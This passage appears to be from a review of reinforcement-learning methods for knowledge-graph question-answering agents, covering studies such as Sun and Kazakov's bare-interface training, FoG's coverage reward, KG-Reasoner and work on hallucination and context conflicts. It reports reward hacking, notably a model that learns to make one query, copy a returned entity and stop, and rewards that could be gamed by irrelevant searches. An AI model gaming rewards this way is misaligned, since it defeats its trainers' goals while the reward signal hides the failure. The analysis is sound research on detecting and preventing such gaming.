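Sun and Kazakov gave Qwen2.5-7B the same four functions but removed most of the help that came with them. Entities appear as machine codes such as `m.0d3k14`, and a failed query returns only an empty list, `[]`, so the model can't tell whether the entity, the relation or both were wrong. A failed Python program, by contrast, usually produces an error message that identifies the faulty line. Sun and Kazakov wanted to know whether the usual training recipe depends on such readable feedback.

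The model first learned the query format from 5,000 runs that a program assembled from templates. After this training, it made about five queries per question but gave almost no answers that matched exactly. Sun and Kazakov then applied GRPO on ComplexWebQuestions with seven training designs, most of them meant to fix a fault in an earlier one. The table gives each design's results at the checkpoint they report. "Correct via tool" means the answer is right and contains an entity the graph returned.

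| What the reward gives credit for | Exact match | Correct via tool | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0% | – | The output format broke down |
| Answer only, with Search-R1's settings | 0% | 0% | The output format broke down |
| Answer, valid calls, a needed relation, reasoning that matches the calls | 32.5% | 0.03% | One useless query per question |
| Answer, variety of functions, non-empty results | 32.2% | 3.0% | The format drifted after step 100 |
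| The same, with a stronger penalty for drift | 38.4% | 3.8% | Stable to at least step 400 |
| Answer, variety of functions, returned entities that appear in the answer | 39.5% | 9.6% | Collapse after step 250 |
| Answer, variety of functions, non-empty results, after self-distillation | 40.0% | 5.8% | Stable |

When the model was rewarded only for its answer, it stopped producing validly formatted answers. With Search-R1's settings, more than a third of its outputs still contained the right answer, but none followed the required format. Sun and Kazakov think correct answers were too rare early on to guide training. This is consistent with how GRPO works, since it gives no signal when every run in a group fails.

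Giving credit for individual steps restored the format, but the model made only one query per question and then answered from memory. It always called `get_tail_relations`, the only function that never returned an empty list. Only one of its 3,531 trajectories reached a correct answer through the tool. When Sun and Kazakov gave it 16 attempts at each of 500 questions, it solved no more of them with the tool than without it.

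Rewarding the model for using different functions led to some real searching, but the reward included nothing to keep the query format stable. By step 150, the model was writing its search commands inside its private reasoning. By step 200, the program could no longer read them, and by step 250 the model was repeating itself and exact match was near zero. Making the drift penalty five times as strong kept the model stable to at least step 400. However, in tests of five penalty strengths, results did not improve steadily as the penalty grew.

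#### Copying an entity and stopping

The collapse in the paper's title came from a reward meant to make the model use what it retrieved. Sun and Kazakov started from the stable model and added a reward term equal to the share of queries that returned an entity appearing word for word in the final answer. This term can be computed without a reference answer. Over 250 steps, the correct-via-tool rate rose from 3.8% to 9.6%, while the model kept making three queries per question. Within the next 50 steps, that rate and exact match both fell to zero, and the model was making only one query per question. Exact match also reached zero by step 300 in each of four runs with different random seeds.

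According to Sun and Kazakov, the model had found a simpler way to earn the new credit, by making one query, copying any entity from the result and stopping. In a perfect run on the Parasite path, three queries return Bong Joon-ho, Daegu and South Korea. Only the last appears in the answer, so the new term is 1/3. A model that makes one query and answers with the entity it returns, "Bong Joon-ho", is wrong but gets 1, three times as much credit.

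The training records fit this explanation. As the collapse began, the average credit for correct answers fell from 0.41 to less than 0.001, while the terms for tool use and copied entities briefly rose. The total reward was highest at step 300, when exact match was already zero, so the reward alone would not have revealed the collapse at that point.

Sun and Kazakov got stronger evidence by changing the rule to withhold the new credit unless a run had made at least two different queries with non-empty results. Three training runs under this rule, tested on 200 questions, ended at steps 300, 350 and 400 without the collapse.

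#### Where the remaining errors arise

Sun and Kazakov analysed the errors of their most accurate 7-billion-parameter model. They set aside the trajectories with malformed queries, leaving 1,958 wrong answers that depended on retrieval. They attributed 95.4% of these to the model failing to choose and chain queries that led to the answer, and the other 4.6% to it failing to extract the answer from what the graph returned.

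Sun and Kazakov also tested whether either the relation or the entity in the model's queries was mainly at fault. In one test, a program replaced the relation in every query with one from the correct path and left the entity unchanged. Exact match rose by only 0.20 percentage points. In the other, the program kept the model's relations and replaced its entities with the closest ones from the correct path, and exact match rose by 0.42 points. Correcting only one of the two is evidently not enough, because a correct relation applied to the wrong entity still leads to the wrong place in the graph, and the next query starts from there. They did not report a test that corrected both at once, which would have shown how much accuracy the model could gain from perfect queries.

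Correcting the relation names hardly helped, even though 70.4% of the first queries in the 818 trajectories that retrieved nothing useful used a name within one character of a correct one. This suggests that an interface that tolerates spelling errors would do little to fix these failures.

The correct-via-tool rate of 5.8% may understate the tool's value. On a sample of 200 questions, the same model averaged 38.4% correct with the tool and 26.4% without it, a difference of 12 percentage points. But part of that drop could occur because the model had learned to answer with a tool.

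#### Repairs and limits

Sun and Kazakov replaced the empty result with an error message stating whether the entity was missing or the relation was unavailable. Under the reward that led to copying, both test runs still collapsed by step 150, which suggests that the empty result was not the main cause. The messages may have given the model more text to copy. Under the earlier reward for varied queries, the messages raised peak accuracy from 34.0% to about 37%, a difference of only five or six questions in a sample of 200.

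Self-distillation worked better. The stable model answered the training questions, and a program kept the 14,082 trajectories that were correct and well formed and that made productive use of the graph. The original model then learned from those trajectories before another round of GRPO. Four runs of this method averaged 40.2% exact match. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with a different recipe also reached 40.2%, so its extra size brought no visible benefit.

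The same recipe failed differently with Llama-3.1-8B, which almost stopped searching. The share of its trajectories that contained a query fell from 44.4% before GRPO to 0.1% after 50 steps. Its accuracy still rose from 28.4% to 34.5% over the first 100 steps, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

Sun and Kazakov limit their findings to one main model, one question set, one training algorithm and one deliberately bare interface. They also chose their checkpoints using test scores. When they repeated the choice using only 800 of the test questions, they selected the same checkpoints, and accuracy on the remaining 2,731 was close to the published figures. They cite GraphWalker, which trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on far more examples, gave it a search tool that ranks results, and scored 79.6% on the same question set. This shows that a model of this size can do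 much better than 40%.

### FoG and credit for the needed evidence

FoG, which Sun, Zhao and colleagues published in October 2026, rewards the model for retrieving the triples that support an answer. This requires a list of those triples for each training question. Recovering the list from a finished question takes a lot of work, so the researchers build the question and the list together, starting from the answer.

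With South Korea as the answer, the process could go like this:

1. A teacher model, Kimi-K2, writes a one-hop question: "Which country is Daegu in?" The evidence is (Daegu, country, South Korea).
2. It replaces Daegu with a description: "Which country is Bong Joon-ho's birthplace in?" This adds (Bong Joon-ho, place of birth, Daegu).
3. It replaces Bong: "Which country is the birthplace of the director of Parasite in?" This adds (Parasite, directed by, Bong Joon-ho).

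At each stage, a program checks that the formal query still returns the answer, and rejects questions that have too many answers or name unnecessary entities. Of 20,000 starting entities, 6,588 led to an accepted question, with about 17 teacher calls each. These checks would not remove the Parasite shortcut, because the question names only one entity and so has no unnecessary one, which means the reward has to discourage the shortcut instead.

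#### The reward for the Parasite question

The reward for a trajectory $\tau$ is

$$R(\tau) = \underbrace{0.7\,F_1 + 0.3\,\mathbb{1}[\text{reached}]}_{\text{outcome}} + \underbrace{0.5\,v}_{\text{valid steps}} + \underbrace{\text{Cov}(\tau)}_{\text{coverage}},$$

where $v$ is the share of turns with a valid action. The table gives the reward for four runs that all answer "South Korea", assuming every action is valid.

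| Run | Outcome | Valid steps | Coverage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Country-of-origin shortcut | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| "Directed by" triple only | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.53 |
| All three needed triples | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

The shortcut earns the full outcome reward but no credit for coverage, so the complete path gets one point more.

During training, FoG assigns the coverage credit to the turn that first retrieves each needed triple. Suppose a group contains two complete runs and two shortcuts, none of which uses a turn to list relations. The three queries in each complete run have a return of 1 + 0.5 + 0.33 = 1.83, and every other turn has 1.5. The GRPO formula, applied to the turns, then gives an advantage of +1 to each query that retrieved needed triples and −1 to every other turn. Without the coverage term, every turn would have the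 same return, and the model would learn nothing from the group. Even the correct final answers in the complete runs get −1, because an answering turn retrieves no triples. When a group also contains wrong answers, the average return falls and the advantage of the correct answers rises.

Each triple earns credit only once because repeated credit encourages repeated queries. When Sun, Zhao and colleagues rewarded every retrieval of a needed triple, 29.4% of queries retrieved one the model already had, compared with 8.6% in the normal version. Coverage on GTSQA fell from 58.6% to 52.2%. Giving all the coverage credit to the final turn also lowered coverage, to 54.3%.

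FoG's reward doesn't penalize irrelevant triples, and coverage alone can't show how many the agent collected. But the number of turns fell during training, which suggests that the model wasn't simply searching more. *GTA-RAG* penalizes wasted searches directly when it trains on documents. It adds 0.25 to the reward for each needed document the model finds for the first time and subtracts 0.1 for a search that finds none.

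#### Coverage and accuracy

Sun, Zhao and colleagues retrained KG-R1 with the same data and Qwen3-4B model as FoG, so the two can be compared fairly directly. Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph used GPT-4o-mini without further training.

| System | WikiWebQuestions: correct | WikiWebQuestions: coverage | GTSQA: correct | GTSQA: coverage | QALD-10: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-on-Graph | 71.9% | 69.9% | 39.3% | 25.4% | 34.1% |
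| Think-on-Graph | 72.8% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 37.3% | 32.2% |
| KG-R1 | 73.0% | 74.5% | 47.7% | 54.1% | 45.4% |
| FoG | 76.9% | 78.3% | 50.5% | 58.6% | 49.0% |

KG-R1 already achieves most of the improvement over the prompted systems. FoG raises coverage of the needed triples on GTSQA by another 4.6 points, but still misses more than 40% of them. Its accuracy lead over KG-R1 is larger on some of the harder structures. On GTSQA, the lead is 1.4 points on one-hop questions and 5.0 points on three-hop chains, but only 2.0 points on four-hop chains.

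One question asks for an airline that operates the Embraer 195 and is based at an airport named after Margaret Kenyatta's father. FoG, Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph all answered "Kenya Airways". FoG made nine queries, which identified her father, the airport, the airline and its aircraft. Think-on-Graph retrieved the father but not the airport or the airline, and Plan-on-Graph retrieved only the link between the airline and the aircraft. Only FoG's trajectory would let a reader check the whole answer.

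The ablations support the claim that the coverage reward causes the improvement. All the versions below start from the same model, fine-tuned on Kimi-K2's trajectories, and the figures are averages over three seeds on GTSQA.

| Training | Correct | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 46.2% | 49.9% |
| GRPO without the coverage reward | 47.0% | 51.4% |
| GRPO with a language model's score in its place | 48.3% | 53.4% |
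| GRPO without the valid-step reward | 48.2% | 57.2% |
| Full FoG | 50.5% | 58.6% |

Without the coverage reward, GRPO hardly changed how much evidence the model retrieved. Having a language model judge the quality of the reasoning helped only a little, perhaps because an explanation can be plausible without complete evidence. But most of the final accuracy came from fine-tuning, where the generated questions also helped. With the same number of questions, the model scored 44.6% on GTSQA when fine-tuned on generated questions, 41.5% on existing training questions, and 46.2% on a mixture.

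FoG's training partly carried over to another graph. Trained only on Wikidata, FoG scored 77.2% on WebQSP with Freebase, 5.6 points more than the model with fine-tuning alone. KG-R1, which was trained on Freebase, scored 82.8% on the same benchmark. Sun, Zhao and colleagues conclude that the reward trains the model to retrieve evidence habitually, but they report only accuracy for this test, not coverage.

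### Learning to backtrack or write whole queries

*KG-Reasoner* (Wang and Yu, 2026) trains a model to recognize when a search has gone wrong and go back. Wang and Yu insert errors into correct chains of reasoning, add the corrections, and fine-tune the model on these examples. When the trained model judges a search result irrelevant, it can call the search tool to backtrack. The tool returns to the previous entity and offers another candidate, and goes back further if none fits. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, backtracking raised accuracy on ComplexWebQuestions from 75.3% to 78.1%.

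KG-Reasoner's reward for searching is $\min(0.5n, 0.8)$, where $n$ is the number of searches. Because of the cap, the model gets no extra reward for searching more than twice. But two irrelevant searches earn the same 0.8 as two useful ones, so the model could get the full search reward and still answer from memory. Wang and Yu report Hit@1, which wouldn't show whether this happens because it only measures whether the top answer is correct.

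*GraphScout* (Ying, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lets the model write code and full database queries instead of choosing from fixed functions. A single query could cover all three Parasite hops, so the model wouldn't have to carry Bong and Daegu from one turn to the next. This could avoid some of the composition errors that Sun and Kazakov found, although one wrong relation name would still make the whole query fail. A stronger model explores the graph to write the training questions and records the entities it passes, which later provide extra reward. Ying and colleagues report that a trained 4-billion-parameter model outperformed prompted systems built on much larger models by an average of 16.7% across five subject areas.

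### Why FoG trained stably when the bare interface did not

The difference in rewards alone could explain the copying collapse, regardless of the interface. In the failed design, the model could raise its credit by changing its answer to match what the graph returned, and by making fewer queries. FoG compares the retrieved triples with a fixed list, so changing the answer doesn't affect coverage, and stopping early loses credit. If a FoG agent retrieved Bong Joon-ho and gave him as the answer, it would earn 0.5 for valid steps and 0.33 for coverage, compared with 2.5 for the complete path. The two-query rule supports this explanation, because it prevented the collapse on the bare interface for as long as the runs lasted.

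The low accuracy on the bare interface needs another explanation, because the stable designs also stayed at or below about 40%. The three studies differ in many other ways.

| | Bare interface | KG-R1 | FoG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B and 7B | Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B |
| Entity names | Machine codes | Mostly readable | Readable |
| Training before GRPO | 5,000 template runs | None | Runs by Kimi-K2 |
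| Turn limit | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Runs per question | 8 | 16 (3B) and 8 (7B) | 4 |
| Weight of drift penalty | Mostly 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.03 |
| GRPO steps | Mostly up to 500 | 400 | 450 |

The model and the four functions are probably not the main problem, because KG-R1 scored 65.9% with the same 7-billion-parameter model, functions and question set. Its scoring seems to accept a list that includes a right answer, which is more lenient than exact match, but this probably doesn't explain a gap of more than 25 points. A weak drift penalty doesn't explain the instability, because KG-R1 and FoG used even weaker ones.

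Readable names and error messages could explain the gap, but so could KG-R1's much smaller search space around the correct answers. The model's ability before reinforcement learning also matters. FoG's model already answered 46.2% of GTSQA questions before GRPO, while the model on the bare interface began with almost no usable answers. KG-R1 learned without such preparation, even without its turn rewards, so a good start isn't necessary when the interface is easier.

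Training the same starting model with FoG's reward on the bare interface would help separate these causes, as would training a model with the copying reward on KG-R1's interface. Neither group reports such a test. FoG's stability is also known only up to 450 steps, and the copying model improved steadily for 250 steps before it collapsed within the next 50.

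## How a model uses the triples it has retrieved

A model can have the triples it needs in its input and still answer incorrectly. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 125 Wikidata questions, with about 50 triples supplied for each. For the one- and two-hop questions, the triples contained the answer in 76 of 82 cases, yet average F1 was 0.82 at one hop and 0.57 at two. Faulty reference answers may explain part of the shortfall. Much of the rest probably arises after retrieval, when the model reads the triples, reconciles them with what it learned in training and reasons about them.

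### Writing the graph as text

A language model reads a sequence of words, so a program first has to write the triples out as text. This step is linearization. The Parasite graph might become:

> Parasite directed by Bong Joon-ho. Bong Joon-ho place of birth Daegu. Daegu country South Korea. Parasite country of origin South Korea.

Bong Joon-ho is one node in the graph, but his name appears twice in the text, so the model has to recognize that both mentions refer to the same person before it can join the two triples. If the program leaves out the nodes' identifiers, the 1982 and 2019 films called *Parasite* look like one film. Terse wording can also hide the direction of a relation, since "Anna parent Boris" doesn't make clear who is whose parent. A list of triples with identifiers loses no facts, because a program could rebuild the graph from it, but the model has to reconstruct the links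 each time it reads the list.

Canedo wrote each question's triples in seven formats. Five of them (plain sentences, a table, and the graph notations Turtle, N-Triples and Cypher) gave almost the same F1, between 0.58 and 0.59. JSON-LD and RDF/XML gave about 0.50. Those two show relations only as Wikidata codes, so Bong's birthplace would look roughly like this:

```
{"rdfs:label": "Bong Joon-ho", "wdt:P19": {"rdfs:label": "Daegu"}}
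```

The model has to know that P19 means "place of birth", and Canedo thinks this accounts for the lower scores. Length evidently doesn't explain them, because N-Triples took 2,383 tokens per question and plain sentences only 644. But Turtle had the highest score even though the paper's printed sample of it, which may be abbreviated, also shows relation codes without names. Canedo did not try adding relation names to JSON-LD, which would test the explanation directly.

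The gap between the best and worst formats was 0.23 on one-hop questions and only 0.04 on three-hop questions. All 43 questions with three or more hops came from QALD-10, and the triples contained the answer for only 16 of them, so for many of these questions no format could have helped. The smaller gap therefore doesn't show that format stops mattering on harder questions.

Awkward formats affect larger models less. The gap between formats was 0.06 for the three larger models in Canedo's test and 0.16 for the three smaller ones. In *Lost in Serialization* (2025), which used graph-theory problems instead of knowledge graphs, gpt-oss-120B scored 88% with every format but one, while smaller models did clearly better with some formats than others. *KG-LLM-Bench* (2025) found average scores of 0.42 with structured JSON, 0.35 with Turtle and 0.34 with JSON-LD, and suggests that long web identifiers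 make the last two hard to read. A compact format with readable names probably avoids most of this loss.

Some entities have no readable name. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* gives the example of `m.0f4vbz`, a Freebase code that stands for the actor Adrien Brody. An agent that has to choose which Oscar-winning actors to follow can't judge a bare code, so it may drop him and never find the directors he worked with.

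Neither the order of the triples nor the presence of irrelevant ones made a measurable difference in Canedo's tests. With the path to the answer in place, replacing all the other triples with ones about an unrelated entity changed F1 by 0.003, and going from 50 triples to 200 changed it by 0.007. This is encouraging for retrievers that return too many triples. However, triples about an unrelated entity are easy to ignore. When a question is about a film, another true triple about that film, such as its country of origin, is easier to mistake for the answer, and average scores across mixed question types wouldn't show how often models make that mistake.

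### Inside a model that has the answer in its prompt

In *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for causes of hallucination in a model's internal signals. They gave Llama-2-7B 5,000 one-hop questions from MetaQA, each with up to 20 triples that included a correct answer. They labelled a response as hallucinated if it did not match the reference exactly and had a word-level F1 below 0.3. This test is lenient, because a response that gives the right director along with four wrong ones would pass if every name has two words.

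Their first measure concerns attention. When a model writes a word, its attention heads assign weights to the earlier words, which determine how much information it takes from each. Li, Han and colleagues divide the input into $S$, the triples on the shortest paths from the question's entity to the reference answer, and $\bar S$, everything else. Structural Shortcut Reliance (SSR) is the average difference between the attention each part receives:

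$$\text{SSR} = \frac{1}{L\,H\,|A|}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i \in A}\left(\alpha_{l,h,i,S} - \alpha_{l,h,i,\bar S}\right),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of heads in each, $A$ the set of answer tokens, and $\alpha$ the attention that a head gives to $S$ or $\bar S$ when the model writes token $i$. The two shares add up to 1, so the median score of 0.727 means that about 86% of the attention went to the shortest paths.

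The other measure, the Semantic Alignment Score (SAS), asks whether the model's internal state resembles the evidence as it writes the answer:

$$\text{SAS} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_{U_i \in \mathcal{E}}\cos(\mathbf{h}_t, \mathbf{g}_i).$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_t$ is the list of numbers that represents answer token $t$ near the end of the network, $\mathbf{g}_i$ is the model's own representation of triple $U_i$, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of shortest-path triples and their neighbours. Each of the $T$ answer tokens is scored by its cosine similarity to its closest triple.

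Li, Han and colleagues split the responses at the median of each score. They then repeated the analysis on two-hop questions. The table gives the share of responses they labelled as hallucinated.

| Attention to shortest path (SSR) | Alignment with evidence (SAS) | One-hop | Two-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 5.0% | 14.8% |
| High | High | 9.5% | 36.4% |
| High | Low | 10.9% | 54.4% |
| Low | Low | 22.2% | 18.4% |

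They conclude that the model hallucinates because it attends too much to shortcuts and fails to absorb the evidence, and then falls back on memory. The one-hop results give little support to the claim about shortcuts. The worst group attended less to the shortest path than most. Among responses with low alignment, those with high attention to the shortest path were wrong half as often as those with low attention to it.

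This makes sense because the score measures attention to the triples on the shortest path, and on one-hop questions the model should read exactly those triples. For "Who directed Parasite?", the shortest path is the triple (Parasite, directed by, Bong Joon-ho), so "shortcut" is a misleading name for it. On two-hop questions, high attention to the path is associated with many more errors, but the number of correct answers may be a simpler explanation. A question with many correct answers has many triples on its shortest paths, which would tend to raise the score, and listing enough of the answers is also harder. The study doesn't separate these effects.

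Alignment predicts correctness better than shortcut attention does, but still weakly. On one-hop questions, its correlation with the correctness label is 0.15, compared with −0.05 for shortcut attention, so separately they account for about 2% and 0.2% of the variation in correctness. Both correlations are statistically significant mainly because the sample is large. Li, Han and colleagues trained a detector on both scores and found that they are more informative in combination. On two-hop questions, though, one high-alignment group had twice the error rate of one low-alignment group.

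A low alignment score also may not mean that the model relied on memory. A response that names someone who isn't in the triples will probably resemble the triples less, whatever caused the mistake. Li, Han and colleagues say they ruled out simple word overlap, but the two checks they cite test only the attention score. They also attribute alignment to the feed-forward layers, which hold much of a model's memory, but $\mathbf{h}_t$ combines the outputs of those layers and the attention heads.

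The same differences between right and wrong responses appeared in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which are newer than Llama 2 (2023) but still small. Li, Han and colleagues acknowledge that they only observed these signals. Showing that low alignment causes errors would require changing the model's internal state and checking whether the answer changes.

### When memory and a triple disagree

Researchers can test which source a model follows by changing the graph. Dell'Oro did this with 1,462 WebQSP questions in a 2025–26 master's thesis, *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*. A program replaced every occurrence of the reference answer in each question's piece of Freebase with a false answer. There were four levels of change. For example, a year moved by 3 years at the "slight" level, 30 at "significant" and 100 at "comical". At the fourth level, most answers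 became meaningless eight-character strings.

Graph-constrained reasoning (GCR) and Reasoning on Graphs (RoG) then retrieved paths, and GPT-4.1-nano wrote the answers. The table covers only questions that the model had answered correctly without the graph and for which the system retrieved a path to the altered answer. It shows the share of answers that matched the graph, the model's memory, or neither.

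| Change to the answer | GCR: graph | GCR: memory | GCR: neither | RoG: graph | RoG: memory | RoG: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 72% | 11% | 17% | 57% | 26% | 17% |
| Significant | 59% | 13% | 28% | 46% | 24% | 30% |
| Comical | 69% | 12% | 19% | 50% | 31% | 19% |
| Meaningless string | 28% | 28% | 44% | 8% | 50% | 42% |

When the altered answer in the graph looked like a real one, the model usually gave it, but far from always. When the altered answer was a meaningless string, the model more often gave the true answer or something else. Rejecting such strings is sensible in this experiment, but Freebase also contains real entities that appear only as codes, and a model that is equally cautious there would reject those too.

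The retrieval method made a large difference, even though the same model wrote the answers. One likely reason is that GCR's path-writing model also proposes an answer for each of its ten paths, so the altered answer appears more often and more prominently. The full GPT-4.1 showed a similar gap on a sample of 86 questions. When it knew the true answer, it followed slight changes 72% of the time with GCR and 53% of the time with RoG.

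Cases where the graph is right and the model's memory is wrong are more relevant to ordinary use. On the unaltered graph, GPT-4.1-nano had a correct path for many questions it had got wrong unaided. Its answers to these questions were still marked wrong 16% of the time with GCR and 24% with RoG. Some of those answers were probably acceptable, since Dell'Oro checked 100 of the unaided answers marked wrong and found that 44 were correct and the reference was at fault.

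Newer models almost always follow a single statement in the prompt that contradicts what they learned in training. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested this with 450 factual questions, using sentences rather than a graph. A typical prompt named the wrong director for a film and then asked who directed it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models gave their own answer first and saw the false statement in the next message, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Models were also more likely to keep their own answer if the subject was well known.

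The same effect may occur in reasoning models, because they often write down a guess before they search, which resembles committing to an answer. An agent that starts with "Bong was probably born in Seoul" might then be less likely to accept a triple that gives Daegu as the birthplace. Jeripity Venkata did not test this, and a guess in private reasoning may affect a model less than an answer it has given to a user.

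A multi-hop question may require the model to accept one altered fact and still use other facts from memory. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) tested models on two-hop questions in which one link had changed. Some models ignored the change, while others relied so heavily on the new fact that they failed to combine it with what they knew. *Task Matters* (2025) found that conflict between the supplied text and a model's memory lowered every model's performance on all tasks that needed knowledge, including those with instructions to use only the text.

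A model can also rely on its memory when the retrieved triples don't contradict it. For example, an agent might be asked which American directors have worked with winners of the Best Actor Oscar. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* points out that many agents use the graph to find the directors but decide from memory which of them are American. An agent might then keep Tom Hooper, who is British, even though it could have checked his nationality in the graph. The paper proposes checking nationality with a second search in the graph.

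When the triples haven't been altered to contradict what the model learned in training, most correct answers seem to agree with them. *Learning Efficient and Generalizable Graph Retriever for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini as a judge, which classified at least 90% of correct answers by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini as based on retrieved information. But when an answer matches a triple, the judge can't tell whether the model used the triple or relied on its training. To distinguish the two, researchers have to alter the triple and check whether the answer changes.

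Telling a model to use only the provided facts can largely stop it from answering from memory. When Canedo gave models this instruction but no facts, F1 was 0.035, compared with 0.299 when the prompt asked for their best answer. With triples about a different question, F1 was 0.005 under the same instruction and 0.231 when the prompt allowed outside knowledge. A strict instruction therefore reduces unsupported answers, including correct ones.

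It isn't clear whether such an instruction hurts performance when retrieval succeeds. Canedo's two prompts produced answers in different formats, and which prompt scored higher depended on how the scoring program read them. Canedo also withdrew an earlier finding that graphs harm performance on long questions, because only the models with a graph had been given the strict instruction. Other comparisons of models with and without a graph could contain the same mistake.

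### What longer reasoning adds

A longer chain of reasoning gives a model more room to connect triples and check its work, but also more chances to introduce a false statement from memory.

Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning can Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*, tested whether graph paths improve the reasoning itself. They asked two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, about 3,500 questions from ComplexWebQuestions, first without and then with relevant Wikidata paths in the prompt. The paths raised exact match from 46% to 63% for QwQ-32B and from 56% to 72% for DeepSeek-R1. They also cut the average length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning from 1,452 tokens to 722, probably because the model had less to recall and fewer possibilities to consider.

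They then used about 6,000 of the traces written with graph paths, a collection they call fs1, to fine-tune six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each model answered questions from six benchmarks without any graph. The training clearly helped the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, but helped those with 3 billion or more only slightly. It seems to have taught a style of reasoning more than a set of facts. Judged by exact match, about a third of the fs1 traces ended in a wrong answer. The experiment provides little evidence about how a larger model would use triples supplied with the question.

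To test the effect of reasoning length directly, Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas either cut off the 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning at a set number of tokens or added the word "Wait" when it would have stopped early. On 1,000 questions from ComplexWebQuestions, accuracy rose until the reasoning reached about 2,000 tokens, then levelled off. Further reasoning evidently doesn't supply a missing fact once a model has recalled what it can.

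The model also answered each question up to 16 times. The chance that at least one answer was right kept rising with more answers, but majority voting scored highest with two and then got worse. That peak comes from the scoring, which counts a tie as correct if it includes the right answer. With two answers, every disagreement is a tie, so the vote counts as right whenever either answer is. The result therefore doesn't show that voting over two answers would help a user who can't tell which one is right.

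Asking a strong model to reason step by step over triples may not help. When Canedo added an instruction to follow connections one hop at a time, average F1 fell by 0.020 on two-hop questions, 0.043 on three-hop questions and 0.031 on four-hop questions. These drops are small, and some of the six models may already reason before they answer, which could have made the instruction redundant. A stricter version, which split each question into hops and showed the model only the triples for the current hop, lowered F1 from 0.578 to 0.520. In that version, a mistake on the first hop carries over to the next, and the model no longer has the other triples that might reveal it.

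#### Rewarding factual reasoning

If long reasoning adds false statements, training could reward true ones. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, tried this with models of 7 billion parameters. Their source of facts is Wikipedia text, not a graph. GPT-4o-mini splits the model's reasoning into single claims, and a smaller model checks whether Wikipedia supports each one. If $N$ claims have support, the factual reward is

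$$R_{\text{fact}} = \min\left(\frac{N}{15},\, 1\right),$$

and the model gets

$$R = \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if the answer is correct,} \\ -1 + R_{\text{fact}} & \text{if it is incorrect,} \end{cases}$$

plus or minus 1 for the output format.

Under this rule, the truth of the reasoning affects the reward only when the answer is wrong. A model that reaches "South Korea" through invented facts about Bong gets the full 2 points. The reward also doesn't penalize unsupported claims, so a trace with 15 true statements and 30 false ones earns full factual credit.

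The table shows results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, in per cent. SimpleQA and ChineseSimpleQA contain short factual questions, and TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions. The last two rows come from tests that removed part of the reward.

| Training | TruthfulQA | SimpleQA | ChineseSimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 37.1 | 4.1 | 12.7 |
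| KnowRL | 38.2 | 4.6 | 13.9 |
| KnowRL without the factual reward | 37.8 | 4.0 | 13.8 |
| KnowRL without the reward for correct answers | 37.8 | 6.2 | 14.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the improvement, and the factual reward added little to the full version. The factual reward worked best on the two sets of short questions when correct answers earned no separate credit, perhaps because it then covered every response, not only the wrong ones. The model still gave wrong answers to about 94% of the SimpleQA questions it chose to answer. This kind of training can't give a small model facts it never learned. KnowRL lowered the SimpleQA score of another model, Skywork-OR1-7B, from 5.2% to 4.6%.

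#### Recall without a source

Ren and colleagues began their work because reasoning models often invent facts when they answer from memory. Training that rewards only correct final answers encourages guessing. The Day After AI's *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals* gives 2025 hallucination rates on SimpleQA of about 75% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 26% for its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini. Both models reason before they answer, so reasoning alone can't explain o4-mini's high rate. Much of the improvement probably came from the newer model declining to answer more often.

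System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, suggest that willingness to abstain still matters in 2026. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered "unsure" to 55.2% of the questions on a multilingual test of factual recall without tools. It was wrong on 12.1%, the lowest error rate among the models compared. Anthropic's card for the later Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that it abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that hallucination is "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6.

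Such reports are hard to compare across companies. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that the card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gives "barely any details" about its internal hallucination test, not even the number of questions. None of these figures compares the same model with and without reasoning, so they can't show how much of the problem reasoning causes. They also measure only how well a model recalls facts, and a model with good triples in its prompt has much less to recall.

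### Whether the written reasoning follows the evidence

A user may check an answer by reading the model's reasoning, assuming that it reflects what the model found. *Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on agents that search text. The paper examined whether each query follows from the reasoning just before it, whether the reasoning after a search uses the results, and whether the final answer appears in the last piece of reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the first two, and a program checked the third.

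The table shows HotpotQA results for agents with 7 billion parameters, all trained with rewards based on outcomes. One version of Search-R1 also had a reward for using the required format.

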